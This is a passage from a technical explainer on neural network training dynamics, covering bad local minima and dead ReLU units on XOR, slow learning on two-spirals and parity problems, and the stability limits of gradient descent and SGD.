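The choice of loss matters too. With squared error, the gradient at a sigmoid output also contains the factor σ(1 − σ), so an output of 0.999 with a target of 0 produces a gradient of only about 0.001. With cross-entropy the factor cancels and the gradient is 0.999. This fits the results in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2019), which found more stationary points with squared error than with cross-entropy on a selection of classification problems.

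### When real local minima appear

A penalty on large weights can create bad local minima at finite weights. Adding 0.001w² to the made-up loss gives it a minimum near w = 4.7, because beyond that point the penalty rises faster than the error falls. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Mehta, Zhao and colleagues penalised all the weights of networks with one to six hidden units and searched for minima with methods from molecular chemistry. They found bad minima even for XOR. The number of minima grew with the number of hidden units and fell with a stronger penalty. This doesn't contradict Hamey, because the penalty changes the loss surface.

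Adding hidden units does not always remove every local minimum either. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of local minima for XOR with three hidden units. This disproved researchers' assumption that a network with one fewer hidden unit than training examples could not have a bad local minimum. They showed that the older proof of this claim holds only for an unusual definition of a local minimum.

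With more data, two sigmoid units can get stuck at finite weights without any penalty. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, constructed ten data points for which a network with two hidden units has a local minimum with a loss of 0.578 and 40% accuracy. With other weights, the same network reaches a loss of 0.382 and 80% accuracy. The example was hard to build because a random data set almost always gave a saddle at the chosen weights, so they adjusted the data points until a minimum appeared.

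*488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* (Coetzee and Stonick, 1996) reports far more saddle points than local minima in two small test problems. A sigmoid network that stalls is therefore more likely to be near a saddle or on a plateau than in a local minimum.

Fukumizu and Amari considered a network that has reached the best fit possible with its number of hidden units. If we replace one unit with two copies and divide its outgoing weight between them, the output is the same however we divide it. The possible divisions therefore form a line of stationary points with equal loss. Under certain conditions, part of this line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles. Noise could help a network that is stuck on such a line, but perhaps slowly.

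If training updates the weights after each example, the weights can settle on the part with the minima, drift along it at random, and escape once they reach a saddle. The drift continues because the smaller network can't fit all the examples, so their gradients still differ. A random walk takes about four times as long to go twice as far, so Fukumizu and Amari expect a long plateau before the escape.

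### ReLU networks fail far more often

Świrszcz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on XOR from random starting weights. They used GD and Adam, a method that rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. These are the shares of runs that solved the problem:

| Hidden units | ReLU, GD | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, GD | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
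| 2 | 23% | 28% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 47% | 52% | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 89% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 89% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Two sigmoid units did as well under gradient descent as seven ReLU units. The number of runs behind each percentage is not reported, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gap between sigmoid and ReLU units is much larger.

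A ReLU differs from a sigmoid mainly in being exactly flat for negative inputs. A ReLU unit therefore receives no gradient from an example on which it is off, whereas a sigmoid unit always receives some, however small.

A ReLU unit with weights (−1, −1) and bias −0.5 has pre-activations of −0.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 on the four XOR points, so it outputs 0 on all of them. Its incoming weights have zero gradient because the ReLU is flat there, and its outgoing weight has zero gradient because the unit outputs 0. This holds for each example separately, so the unit's gradient is zero on every batch. Its gradient noise is therefore exactly zero, and neither noise nor a different data order can revive it. In a deeper layer, a dead unit could revive if earlier layers changed its inputs, but here the inputs are the data.

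ReLU units are often dead at the start, meaning that they are off on all four XOR points. If we draw the two weights and the bias uniformly from the same range around zero, a unit is dead with probability 13/48, or 27%, by Bland's geometry of the weight space. XOR needs at least two live units, because a network with only one separates the plane with a single straight line. Both units of a two-unit network are live with probability (35/48)², or 53%, so 47% of runs could not learn XOR however long they trained. The chance of having fewer than two live units falls to 6% with four units and 0.2% with seven.

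GD failed much more often than this, in 77%, 30% and 11% of runs respectively. The comparison is rough because Świrszcz and colleagues may have drawn their weights differently, but it suggests that dead starts cause only some of the failures.

If a whole layer is off on every example, the network outputs a constant. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that, for regression with squared error, this is always a local minimum, and a bad one if the first layer has at least three units and the targets depend on the inputs. On XOR the output would settle at 0.5 for every point. With SGD the output bias would still fluctuate, but the hidden units would not change.

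### Live units in the wrong place

A run can also get stuck even if none of its units are dead. Suppose a network has an output bias of 2/3 and two ReLU units with bias −1.5, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with weights (1.2, 0.8). Each unit outputs 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. If both outgoing weights are −2/3, the network correctly outputs 0 at (1, 1), but it outputs 2/3 at the other three points, where the targets are 0, 1 and 1.

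This is a bad local minimum. After any small change to the weights, both units are still off at those three points, so the network gives all three the same output. The best single output for targets 0, 1 and 1 is their average, 2/3, so GD stays where it is.

SGD adds some noise here. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, drawing (1, 0) raises the output bias from 0.667 to 0.7 but doesn't change the hidden units, because they are off. If the next draw is (1, 1), the network outputs 0.033 instead of 0, and correcting this raises each unit's input at (1, 0) by about 0.004. The second unit's input must rise by 0.3 to switch it on there, which would take nearly 70 such updates in the same direction. But the updates reverse whenever the output bias falls below 2/3, and drawing (0, 0) lowers it. A higher learning rate or a very long run might switch the unit on, but a short run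 at this rate almost certainly won't.

Świrszcz and colleagues give similar examples for regression. In one, a single ReLU unit is trained on five points on a line and fits the three rightmost points perfectly. The errors on the other two are 3 and −3, which cancel, so the gradient for the output bias is zero. The summed squared error is 18. A different position for the unit gives 14, but GD can't reach it by going downhill. In another example, three units have to cover a left and a right group of points, and training can get stuck with two units on the group that needs only one.

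They used the same idea to make XOR harder. Their "flattened XOR" has targets of 1 at (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) and targets of 0 at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). No line separates the two classes, but the four points now lie in a narrow strip. Most runs did worse on it:

| Hidden units | ReLU, GD | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, GD | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
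| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 6 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

Failed networks were almost linear near the data. Świrszcz and colleagues suggest that, in ReLU networks, most of the points had fallen on the same linear piece, so the network could only fit a linear compromise to them. They also conclude that Adam makes networks more likely to get stuck. Their results clearly support this for sigmoid units on the flattened problem, but on ordinary XOR with ReLU units, Adam did about as well as gradient descent or slightly better.

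They report that SGD can solve flattened XOR with two hidden units, whereas full-batch methods sometimes fail. This is some evidence that noise helps stuck runs escape. However, they give no success rate for SGD, and GD also succeeds in some runs, so it isn't clear how much the noise helps.

### What extra width does

Extra units can turn a bad local minimum into a point that GD leaves at once. Adding a third unit with weights (−1, −1), bias 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0 to the stuck network with two live units doesn't change the network's output. The new unit outputs 0.5 at (0, 0), where the network's output is too high by 2/3, and 0 at the other three points. The slope of the average loss with respect to its outgoing weight is therefore (2/3 × 0.5)/4, or about 0.083. GD makes this weight negative, which lowers the network's output at (0, 0) and lets the output bias rise towards 1. The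 network can then fit all four points.

A dead third unit would have changed nothing. Width helps by making it more likely that some unit is active on the inputs where the network needs one.

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, prove that a small network often fails to learn XOR. They use inputs of −1 and 1, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the positive class and the other two points in the negative class. Their network has k ReLU units that add to the output and k that subtract from it. The units have no biases, and gradient descent trains only their incoming weights, starting from small Gaussian values. The smallest network that can solve the problem has k = 2, or four units, and training it fails with probability at least 0.75.

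The two positive points are opposites, so each adding unit is on at exactly one of them, with an equal chance of either. Two adding units therefore cover both positive points with probability ½. The two subtracting units also cover both negative points with probability ½, so all four points are covered only a quarter of the time.

Training never repairs a missing point in this network. Suppose every adding unit is on at (−1, −1) and off at (1, 1). The example (1, 1) gives these units no gradient, (−1, −1) pushes them further from (1, 1), and the two negative examples push them at right angles to it. No example moves the units towards (1, 1), so no batch does either, in any order. SGD would therefore fail in these cases just as GD does, because its updates are noisy but none of them moves a unit towards (1, 1).

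With k pairs of units, the chance that all four points have a unit is (1 − 2^(1−k))², which is 25% for k = 2, 77% for k = 4 and 98% for k = 8. For k above 16, Brutzkus and Globerson prove that GD reaches zero loss with probability at least about 99.7%, within roughly 30 steps for k = 17. The four-unit networks of Świrszcz and colleagues failed only 30% of the time, perhaps because they could also adjust their biases and outgoing weights.

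What seems to matter is width beyond what the problem needs. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a student network to copy a teacher, with random Gaussian inputs instead of the XOR points. They calculated the loss over all possible inputs exactly, so training had no sampling noise. For each pair of sizes they ran GD 1,000 times, and verified by computer that nearly all the points where it stopped with a high loss were close to true local minima. The table shows the share of runs that ended at one:

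| Units in teacher | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

When the student was the same size as its teacher, it got stuck more often as both grew, reaching 94% of the time at 20 units. The experiments only covered students of up to 20 units, so two extra units may not be enough for larger teachers.

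### What the starting weights do

The starting weights can also decide whether a run gets stuck. Bland reports results from Hirose and colleagues (1991), who trained two-unit sigmoid networks on XOR from different ranges of starting weights. All runs failed when the weights lay within ±0.05, none failed at ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed at ±5. Very small weights start a network near a stationary point where all the weights are zero, and GD may take a long time to leave it. Very large weights start the network with saturated units. Bland could not reproduce an effect this strong, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

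For ReLU units on the 0-and-1 version of XOR, a small positive bias ensures that no unit starts dead, because every unit is on at (0, 0). The units can still be on at the wrong points, and a unit can still die during training.

Retraining from new random starting weights is also a way to use randomness without gradient noise. If a two-unit ReLU network succeeds in 23% of runs, at least one of nine independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.77⁹, or about 90%. A single run with seven units has about the same chance of success.

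## Why do spirals and parities take gradient descent so long?

In the two-spirals problem, a network has to separate two sets of points that wind around each other on a plane. Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation proposed it as a test for backpropagation. Each spiral has 97 points and makes three full turns. Point i, counting from 0 at the outer end, lies at an angle of iπ/16 and a distance of 6.5 − i/16 from the centre. The second spiral is the first rotated by half a turn.

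Each turn brings a spiral 2 units closer to the centre, and the other spiral runs through the middle of the gap, so the two classes are only 1 unit apart. The vertical line through the centre contains 14 of the 194 points, and their targets alternate between 0 and 1. To classify them, the network's output has to switch between 0 and 1 13 times along the line, whereas a single sigmoid unit switches once. At the outer end, neighbouring points on the same spiral are about 1.27 units apart, so an outermost point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class.

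### The two-spirals record

*Two Spirals*, the description that Scott Fahlman kept with the benchmark, lists these training times:

| Hidden layers | Training method | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 5 units, with shortcuts (138 weights) | Standard backpropagation | 20,000 |
| The same | Cross-entropy loss | 11,000 |
| The same | Quickprop, a faster update rule, with a modified loss | 7,900 |
| 20 and 10 units, no shortcuts (281 weights) | Standard backpropagation | 13,900 |
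| 16 and 8 units, no shortcuts (193 weights) | Standard backpropagation | 300,000 |
| 5, 5 and 5 units | Backpropagation with noise in the sigmoid's slope | 4,000 |
| 12 to 19 units, added one at a time | Cascade-correlation | 1,700 |

Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock obtained the first three results, each an average of three runs. The runs varied a lot; those with cross-entropy took 16,200, 8,600 and 7,600 epochs. Fahlman and Lebiere report in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* that Wieland's own group needed 150,000 to 200,000 epochs with a modified version of backpropagation and never solved the problem with the standard one.

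The remedies suggest several causes. Cross-entropy nearly halved the training time, which fits the earlier explanation that squared error gives a saturated output unit almost no gradient. Lang and Witbrock's shortcuts connected every unit to all the earlier layers, so the gradient could reach the early units without passing through every sigmoid in between. Width also mattered, since cutting the layers from 20 and 10 units to 16 and 8 made training take about 20 times as long, even though the smaller network still had more weights than Lang and Witbrock's.

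Russell Leighton, also of MITRE, got the 4,000-epoch result by adding a random number between 0 and 0.05 to the sigmoid's slope whenever backpropagation used it. This raises a saturated unit's average slope to about 0.025, some 550 times its true slope at an input of 10, so the unit keeps learning. Because the random number is never negative, it mostly serves to keep the slope away from zero, and adding a constant 0.025 might have worked as well. This differs from gradient noise, which Leighton's runs did not have because he updated the weights only once per epoch. A few runs got stuck with one or two points wrong, and the benchmark's description gives no cause.

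Fahlman and Lebiere blamed slow training on what they called the moving target problem, in which all the hidden units change at once and each has to adapt to the others' changes. Their cascade-correlation method starts with no hidden units. It trains eight candidate units from different random starting weights until their outputs correlate as strongly as possible with the network's remaining errors, adds the best one, freezes its incoming weights, and repeats. All 100 runs succeeded, using about 19 million multiplications each, against 1.1 billion for Lang and Witbrock's standard backpropagation. The method uses random starting weights but does not rely on noisy updates.

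*Deep Learning in Target Space* (2020) trained a small tanh network on the same 194 points, always using the full batch, so there was no gradient noise. Ordinary gradient descent took about 40,000 epochs to learn most of the training set. The paper also tested a method that adjusts the desired input of each unit on each example, then uses least squares to calculate the weights that come closest to producing those inputs. This method took about 1,000 epochs, and the trained network classified new points between the training points well. Each step took 3.5 times as long, so training was about eleven times faster overall.

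The change of variables sped up training by making gradient descent move faster between stationary points. It leaves those points where they were, so it did not remove any places where training could get stuck.

### Smooth functions first

Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) trained networks on targets made of waves with different frequencies. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times larger. Small changes to the weights also damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones, which suggests that many weights have to work together to produce high frequencies. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) found the same order in classification, where an image network's boundary between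 classes was smooth at first and gained finer detail only later.

Part of the explanation comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes how it splits the network's error into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast it shrinks. In very wide networks, where the kernel barely changes during training, the fraction of a pattern that remains after t steps is

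(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

Suppose a smooth pattern has λ = 1, a rapidly varying one has λ = 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.5. The smooth pattern's error falls below 1% of its starting size in 7 steps, while the other's takes about 9,200. Raising the learning rate cannot remove this difference, because above 2 the smooth pattern's error grows at every step.

A function that separates the spirals has to vary rapidly across the plane, so spectral bias would explain the long training without any bad minimum. This is an inference, since none of the spiral experiments measured frequencies. The sigmoid and tanh units of the early networks probably lengthened training further. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), spectral bias is stronger with smooth activation functions than with ReLU, which can put a kink in the output at every unit.

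Width, ReLU and Adam make an easy version of the spirals easy, but not a hard one. Leimkuhler, Matthews and Vlaar (2019), in *Partitioned integrators for thermodynamic parameterization of neural networks*, trained a single hidden layer of 500 ReLU units on 1,000 points, with batches of 20. After 10,000 steps the test accuracies were:

| Method | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 96% | 58% |
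| SGD with added Gaussian noise | 74% | 54% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% |
| AdLaLa | 99% | 80% |

AdLaLa, their own method, gives the weights momentum, adds random noise, and adjusts the friction on the hidden layer to keep the weights moving at a set average speed. On spirals with two turns, networks with only 20 hidden units averaged 79% accuracy over 100 runs with SGD, 84% with Adam and 93% with AdLaLa. Whatever the method, the networks separated the outer parts of the spirals first and worked inwards.

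Leimkuhler and colleagues also tested AdLaLa with and without its added noise, using 100 units on a four-turn spiral. With enough noise, it reached nearly 100% accuracy after 50,000 steps; without it, accuracy was no better than guessing. This is the best evidence that noise helps on spirals, but the noise was artificial, and the minibatch noise present in every run was not enough. Adding noise also makes the method raise its friction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Since adding plain Gaussian noise to SGD made results worse, the benefit may depend on combining noise with friction.

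One proposed explanation is that SGD struggles because of barriers in the loss. Along a straight line from the starting weights to the final weights, the loss usually rose before it fell for spirals with two or more turns, but not for spirals with one turn or for handwritten digits. Training does not follow that line, though, so SGD may never have encountered these barriers.

### Parities and the missing signal

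In a parity problem, each input has n bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of k of them has an odd sum. XOR is the case n = k = 2. Gaussian elimination finds the subset easily, because each example gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Gradient descent is much slower, because finding only part of the subset does not improve accuracy. If the hidden subset is bits 1, 2 and 3, a network that computes the parity of bits 1 and 2 is wrong whenever bit 3 is 1, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

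Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one. For squared error, with labels y of ±1 and network output f, the gradient is the average over all inputs of

(f − y)∇f

Only the term y∇f depends on the hidden subset, and its average is the correlation between the parity and ∇f. The 2ⁿ possible parities are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared correlations of ∇f with all of them add up to at most the average squared length of ∇f. That average is at most some number G², so the squared correlation, averaged over all the parities, is at most G²/2ⁿ.

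For n = 30, the part of the gradient that identifies the subset is typically no larger than G/32,768. Sampling noise shrinks as 1/√B for a batch of B examples, so reducing it to that size would take a batch of about a billion, which is about the number of possible 30-bit inputs. A wider or deeper network does not change the bound unless it makes G enormous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 10n hidden units to compute the parity of random subsets of n input bits. Learning became harder as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time. They did not think local minima or saddle points were the cause.

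The theorem describes only the gradient averaged over all inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this does not prove that SGD fails, because the gradients on individual examples can still reveal the subset. The theorem also assumes that the subset is drawn at random, so one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, might still be easy to learn. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with small random perturbations learns nothing useful about any fixed parity above a certain size.

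### The long plateau and the sudden success

When the subset is small, there are far fewer possibilities. Thirty bits have about a billion subsets, but only 4,060 contain exactly three bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on fresh random examples, with inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, subsets of 2, 3 or 4 bits, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. In most networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly.

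SGD does not seem to find the subset by random search. If it did, the first steps would be as likely to succeed as any others, and a few lucky runs would finish very early. Barak and colleagues saw no such early finishes in a million runs. When they restarted training from the same weights with different random batches, the runs took similar times. Different starting weights gave quite different times, so the sampling noise had little to do with when a run succeeded.

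Their explanation is that the gradient already favours the right bits while the error is still flat. For example, a ReLU unit might receive five inputs of ±1, with a label equal to x₁x₂ and all weights starting at 1. If the loss is −y times the unit's output, averaged over all 32 input combinations, one step of gradient descent raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ by 0.1875η each and lowers the other three by 0.0625η each. The unit cannot compute the parity, but its weights are now larger on the two bits that determine the label.

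For fixed k, this difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants, that is 900 examples for n = 30 and k = 3, and 27,000 for k = 4.

Steady progress can still produce a plateau. Barak and colleagues analysed a network that multiplies k weighted sums together, where each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. If all three relevant weights start equal and k = 3, then

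dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1/w₀ − t)

From w₀ = 0.01, the weight takes 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 9 to reach 1, then shoots upwards before time 100. The calculation includes no noise, and plain gradient descent with tiny steps shows the same long wait followed by sudden success.

### Does noise help with a weak signal?

Gradient noise mostly gets in the way. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, the least robust networks, including those with the minimum width needed for the parity, succeeded only with batches of 16 or more. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tested the effect of noise on a different task that also has a long plateau. Raising the learning rate to add noise made the escape from the plateau 3.6 times slower, and adding noise through the batch size made it 1.8 times slower for the same amount of data.

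Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved similar limits for ordinary SGD with one example per step. They studied targets that depend on only a few directions among d inputs. When the signal is weak, the weights move almost like a random walk. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.01 with any given direction, and taking more steps lengthens the weight vector without turning it toward the directions the target depends on. For targets that vary periodically, which extend parities to continuous inputs, they proved that the number of examples two-layer networks need grows faster than any polynomial in d. They expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the total number of examples.

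In one case, noise did help with parities. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) trained networks on sparse parities from a fixed set of examples, again with random noise added to each step, and found that a moderate amount of noise reduced the number of examples needed.

Small batches can also have an advantage that has little to do with randomness. A statistical query algorithm receives only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance, and cannot learn parities efficiently. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, asked when SGD can do better. They limited gradients to between −1 and 1 and rounded them to multiples of a precision ρ. If the batch size B is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can simulate any method that learns from individual examples, including Gaussian elimination.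 If B is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than statistical query algorithms.

With ρ = 1/1,024, the first limit is 128 examples and the second is about a million times log(n). What happens between them is unknown. A batch of one needs a precision of only 1/8 because its gradient can carry that example's bits directly. A large batch averages the bits of many examples, but finer arithmetic can recover them. Abbe and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent on 50,000 examples is just as powerful if ρ is below 1/400,000. The advantage therefore comes from access to individual examples, which GD can have without gradient noise.

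These results rely on specially constructed networks, so they provide little evidence about ordinary ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the impossibility proofs are also limited, applying most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the loss averaged over all inputs and less directly to minibatch SGD.

Changing the data can help more than changing the noise. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) drops the assumption that examples are independent and makes each one a small random change to the previous one. If one bit flips between two examples and the label flips too, that bit must be in the hidden subset. A two-layer network trained with a loss designed to exploit this learns efficiently. Large batches with standard losses gain almost nothing from the correlation, but experiments suggest that small batches sometimes benefit.

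### A trap or a weak signal?

In the stuck ReLU networks on XOR, the full-batch gradient was exactly zero, so measuring it more accurately would not have helped. Only a large enough jump in the weights or a new initialisation could have. In the five-bit parity above, the gradient is small but points towards the right bits. A larger batch helps by estimating that gradient more accurately, while random perturbations make it harder to detect.

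A weak signal can make training fail even when the loss surface has no traps. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step up a tree, mostly by multiplication. They proved that, for any target such a network can represent, every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. These networks can represent parities exactly, but gradient descent cannot learn parities in polynomial time.

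The difficulty comes from extremely flat saddle points. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, moving a small distance d can lower the loss at most in proportion to d^(n/2). With 30 bits, moving 0.1 changes the loss by something like 10⁻¹⁵. The loss has no downward curvature at these points, so the guarantees for escaping strict saddles do not apply. A run that reached one would seem to be in a bad local minimum.

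## Which minima can noisy training stay in?

Training can come close to a minimum but be unable to stay there because its steps are too large for a valley that narrow. GD therefore cannot stay in some minima, however low their loss, and SGD cannot stay in even more of them.

### The limit for gradient descent

Near a minimum at w = 0, the loss of a one-weight model rises roughly as aw²/2, where a is the curvature. The slope is aw, so a GD step gives

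w ← (1 − ηa)w

The weight approaches 0 only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/a. With a curvature a of 20, a learning rate η of 0.09 multiplies the weight by −0.8 at each step, so it switches sides of the minimum but gets closer each time. A rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, so it moves farther away with each step.

With many weights, GD does this separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and one unstable direction is enough to drive it away. GD can therefore settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Stability researchers usually call this eigenvalue the sharpness.

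### The limit for SGD

At an interpolating minimum every example has zero slope, but the examples can still differ in curvature. When SGD draws an example with curvature aᵢ, it multiplies the weight by 1 − ηaᵢ. Some draws may shrink the weight and others enlarge it, so Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, asked whether the average of w² stays bounded. If the curvatures have mean a and variance s², each step multiplies that average by

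(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

The minimum is stable in this sense if the result is at most 1. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

η ≤ 2a/(a² + s²)

With s = 0 this is GD's limit of 2/a, and any spread in the curvatures lowers it.

Suppose the two training examples have curvatures 1 and 1 at one minimum, and 0 and 2 at another. The mean is 1 in both cases, so GD is stable at both minima up to a learning rate of 2. SGD with one example per batch is also stable up to 2 at the first minimum, but at the second, s² = 1 and the limit falls to 1. At a learning rate of 1.2, GD multiplies the weight by −0.2 at each step near the second minimum and converges quickly. SGD leaves the weight unchanged when it draws the flat example and multiplies it by −1.4 when it draws the steep one, so no draw moves the weight closer to the minimum.

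Larger batches average out the differences in curvature between examples. If half of a large training set has curvature 0 and the other half 2, the limit on the learning rate is 2/(1 + 1/B) for batch size B. That is 1 for single examples, 1.6 for batches of 4 and 1.94 for batches of 32.

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained networks with squared error on 1,000 images, either clothing photographs from the FashionMNIST set or aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. GD mostly ended almost exactly at its limit:

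| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, clothing | Sharpness, aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

They also started SGD from a minimum that GD had found on the clothing images at a rate of 0.1. Their rule of thumb is that, with many weights, SGD can stay at a minimum only if the spread s is at most about √B/η. The spread at this minimum was 45.2, while the limit is 10 for single examples and 20 for batches of 4, and SGD left the minimum in both cases. In a version with 200 extra, randomly labelled images, the spread was 51.7, and SGD stayed when using batches of 100, for which the limit is about 100.

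Smaller batches also led to flatter minima, which a limit on the spread does not by itself require. But sharpness and spread were roughly proportional across all the networks tested, so limiting the spread in effect limited the sharpness too.

### Later versions of the limit

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, found the exact stability limit for any number of weights, building on a condition by Ma and Ying that was hard to evaluate. They proved that the limit never rises when the batch gets smaller. It equals the limit of a simpler procedure that takes a single-example step with probability of about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise. With batches of 32, about 31 of every 32 steps in that procedure would be full-batch steps, which is why moderate batches behave much like GD.

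They checked this on handwritten digits, starting from large weights so that the nearest minimum was unstable and training had to find another. The final sharpness was almost exactly 2/η with batches of 32 or more, and far lower with very small batches. For batches of one and two, a lower bound on the quantity that determines their exact limit matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates.

A different result bounds the trace of the Hessian. According to *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the trace at a stable minimum is at most 2/η, regardless of the number of weights or examples. For squared error with one output and one example per batch, this follows from one of Mulayoff and Michaeli's simpler conditions:

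η ≤ 2 × trace(H) / average of |Hᵢ|²

Here |Hᵢ|² is the sum of the squared entries of example i's Hessian. At an interpolating minimum, each example's loss curves in only one direction, so |Hᵢ| equals the trace of Hᵢ. The average of the squared traces is at least the square of the average trace, which gives η ≤ 2/trace(H).

This can reverse which of two minima is easier to stay in. GD can stay in a minimum with eigenvalues 6 and 6 at learning rates up to 0.33, but in one with eigenvalues 10 and 0 only up to 0.2. Under the trace bound, single-example SGD can stay in the first only up to 0.17 and in the second perhaps up to 0.2.

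All these limits are for the average of w². The test that Ziyin and colleagues used for saddles is based on the typical run and is more lenient. With curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8, the learning-rate limit is 0.552 for the average and 0.560 for the typical run, against 1 for GD, so the choice of test hardly matters. In other cases, by the typical-run test, SGD could converge at learning rates far above GD's limit. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that extensive experiments by others never showed this.

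### The edge of stability

None of this explains why training should end up at its stability limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that GD keeps moving into sharper regions for as long as it is stable, which they call progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, GD would need a learning rate under 0.0009.

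At practical learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above it. In a small network with η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, after which the weights oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, then resumed falling with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again, so the learning rate had been holding it down.

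They could not explain why progressive sharpening happens. It is weaker in wider networks and on easier tasks, and with cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls at the end of training.

In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) describe Damian and co-authors' explanation of why GD doesn't diverge. Near the floor of a valley the loss is about Sx²/2, where x is the distance from the floor along the sharpest direction and S is the curvature, which varies along the valley. Reducing S lowers the loss more when x is large, so big swings push the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. The swings then die down and sharpening resumes.

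Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. At each step

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

and y changes by η(α − βx²/2), where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β measures how strongly the swings reduce it. The sharpness holds steady when x² = 2α/β. With SGD, noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. To keep x² steady, the factor (1 + ηy)² has to shrink x² by the same amount:

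(1 − (1 + ηy)²) × 2α/β = η²σ², so y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α)

SGD therefore settles at a sharpness below 2/η, and it settles lower with smaller batches, which have more noise. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched the gaps they measured between the sharpness and 2/η in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

### What reaches the limit under SGD

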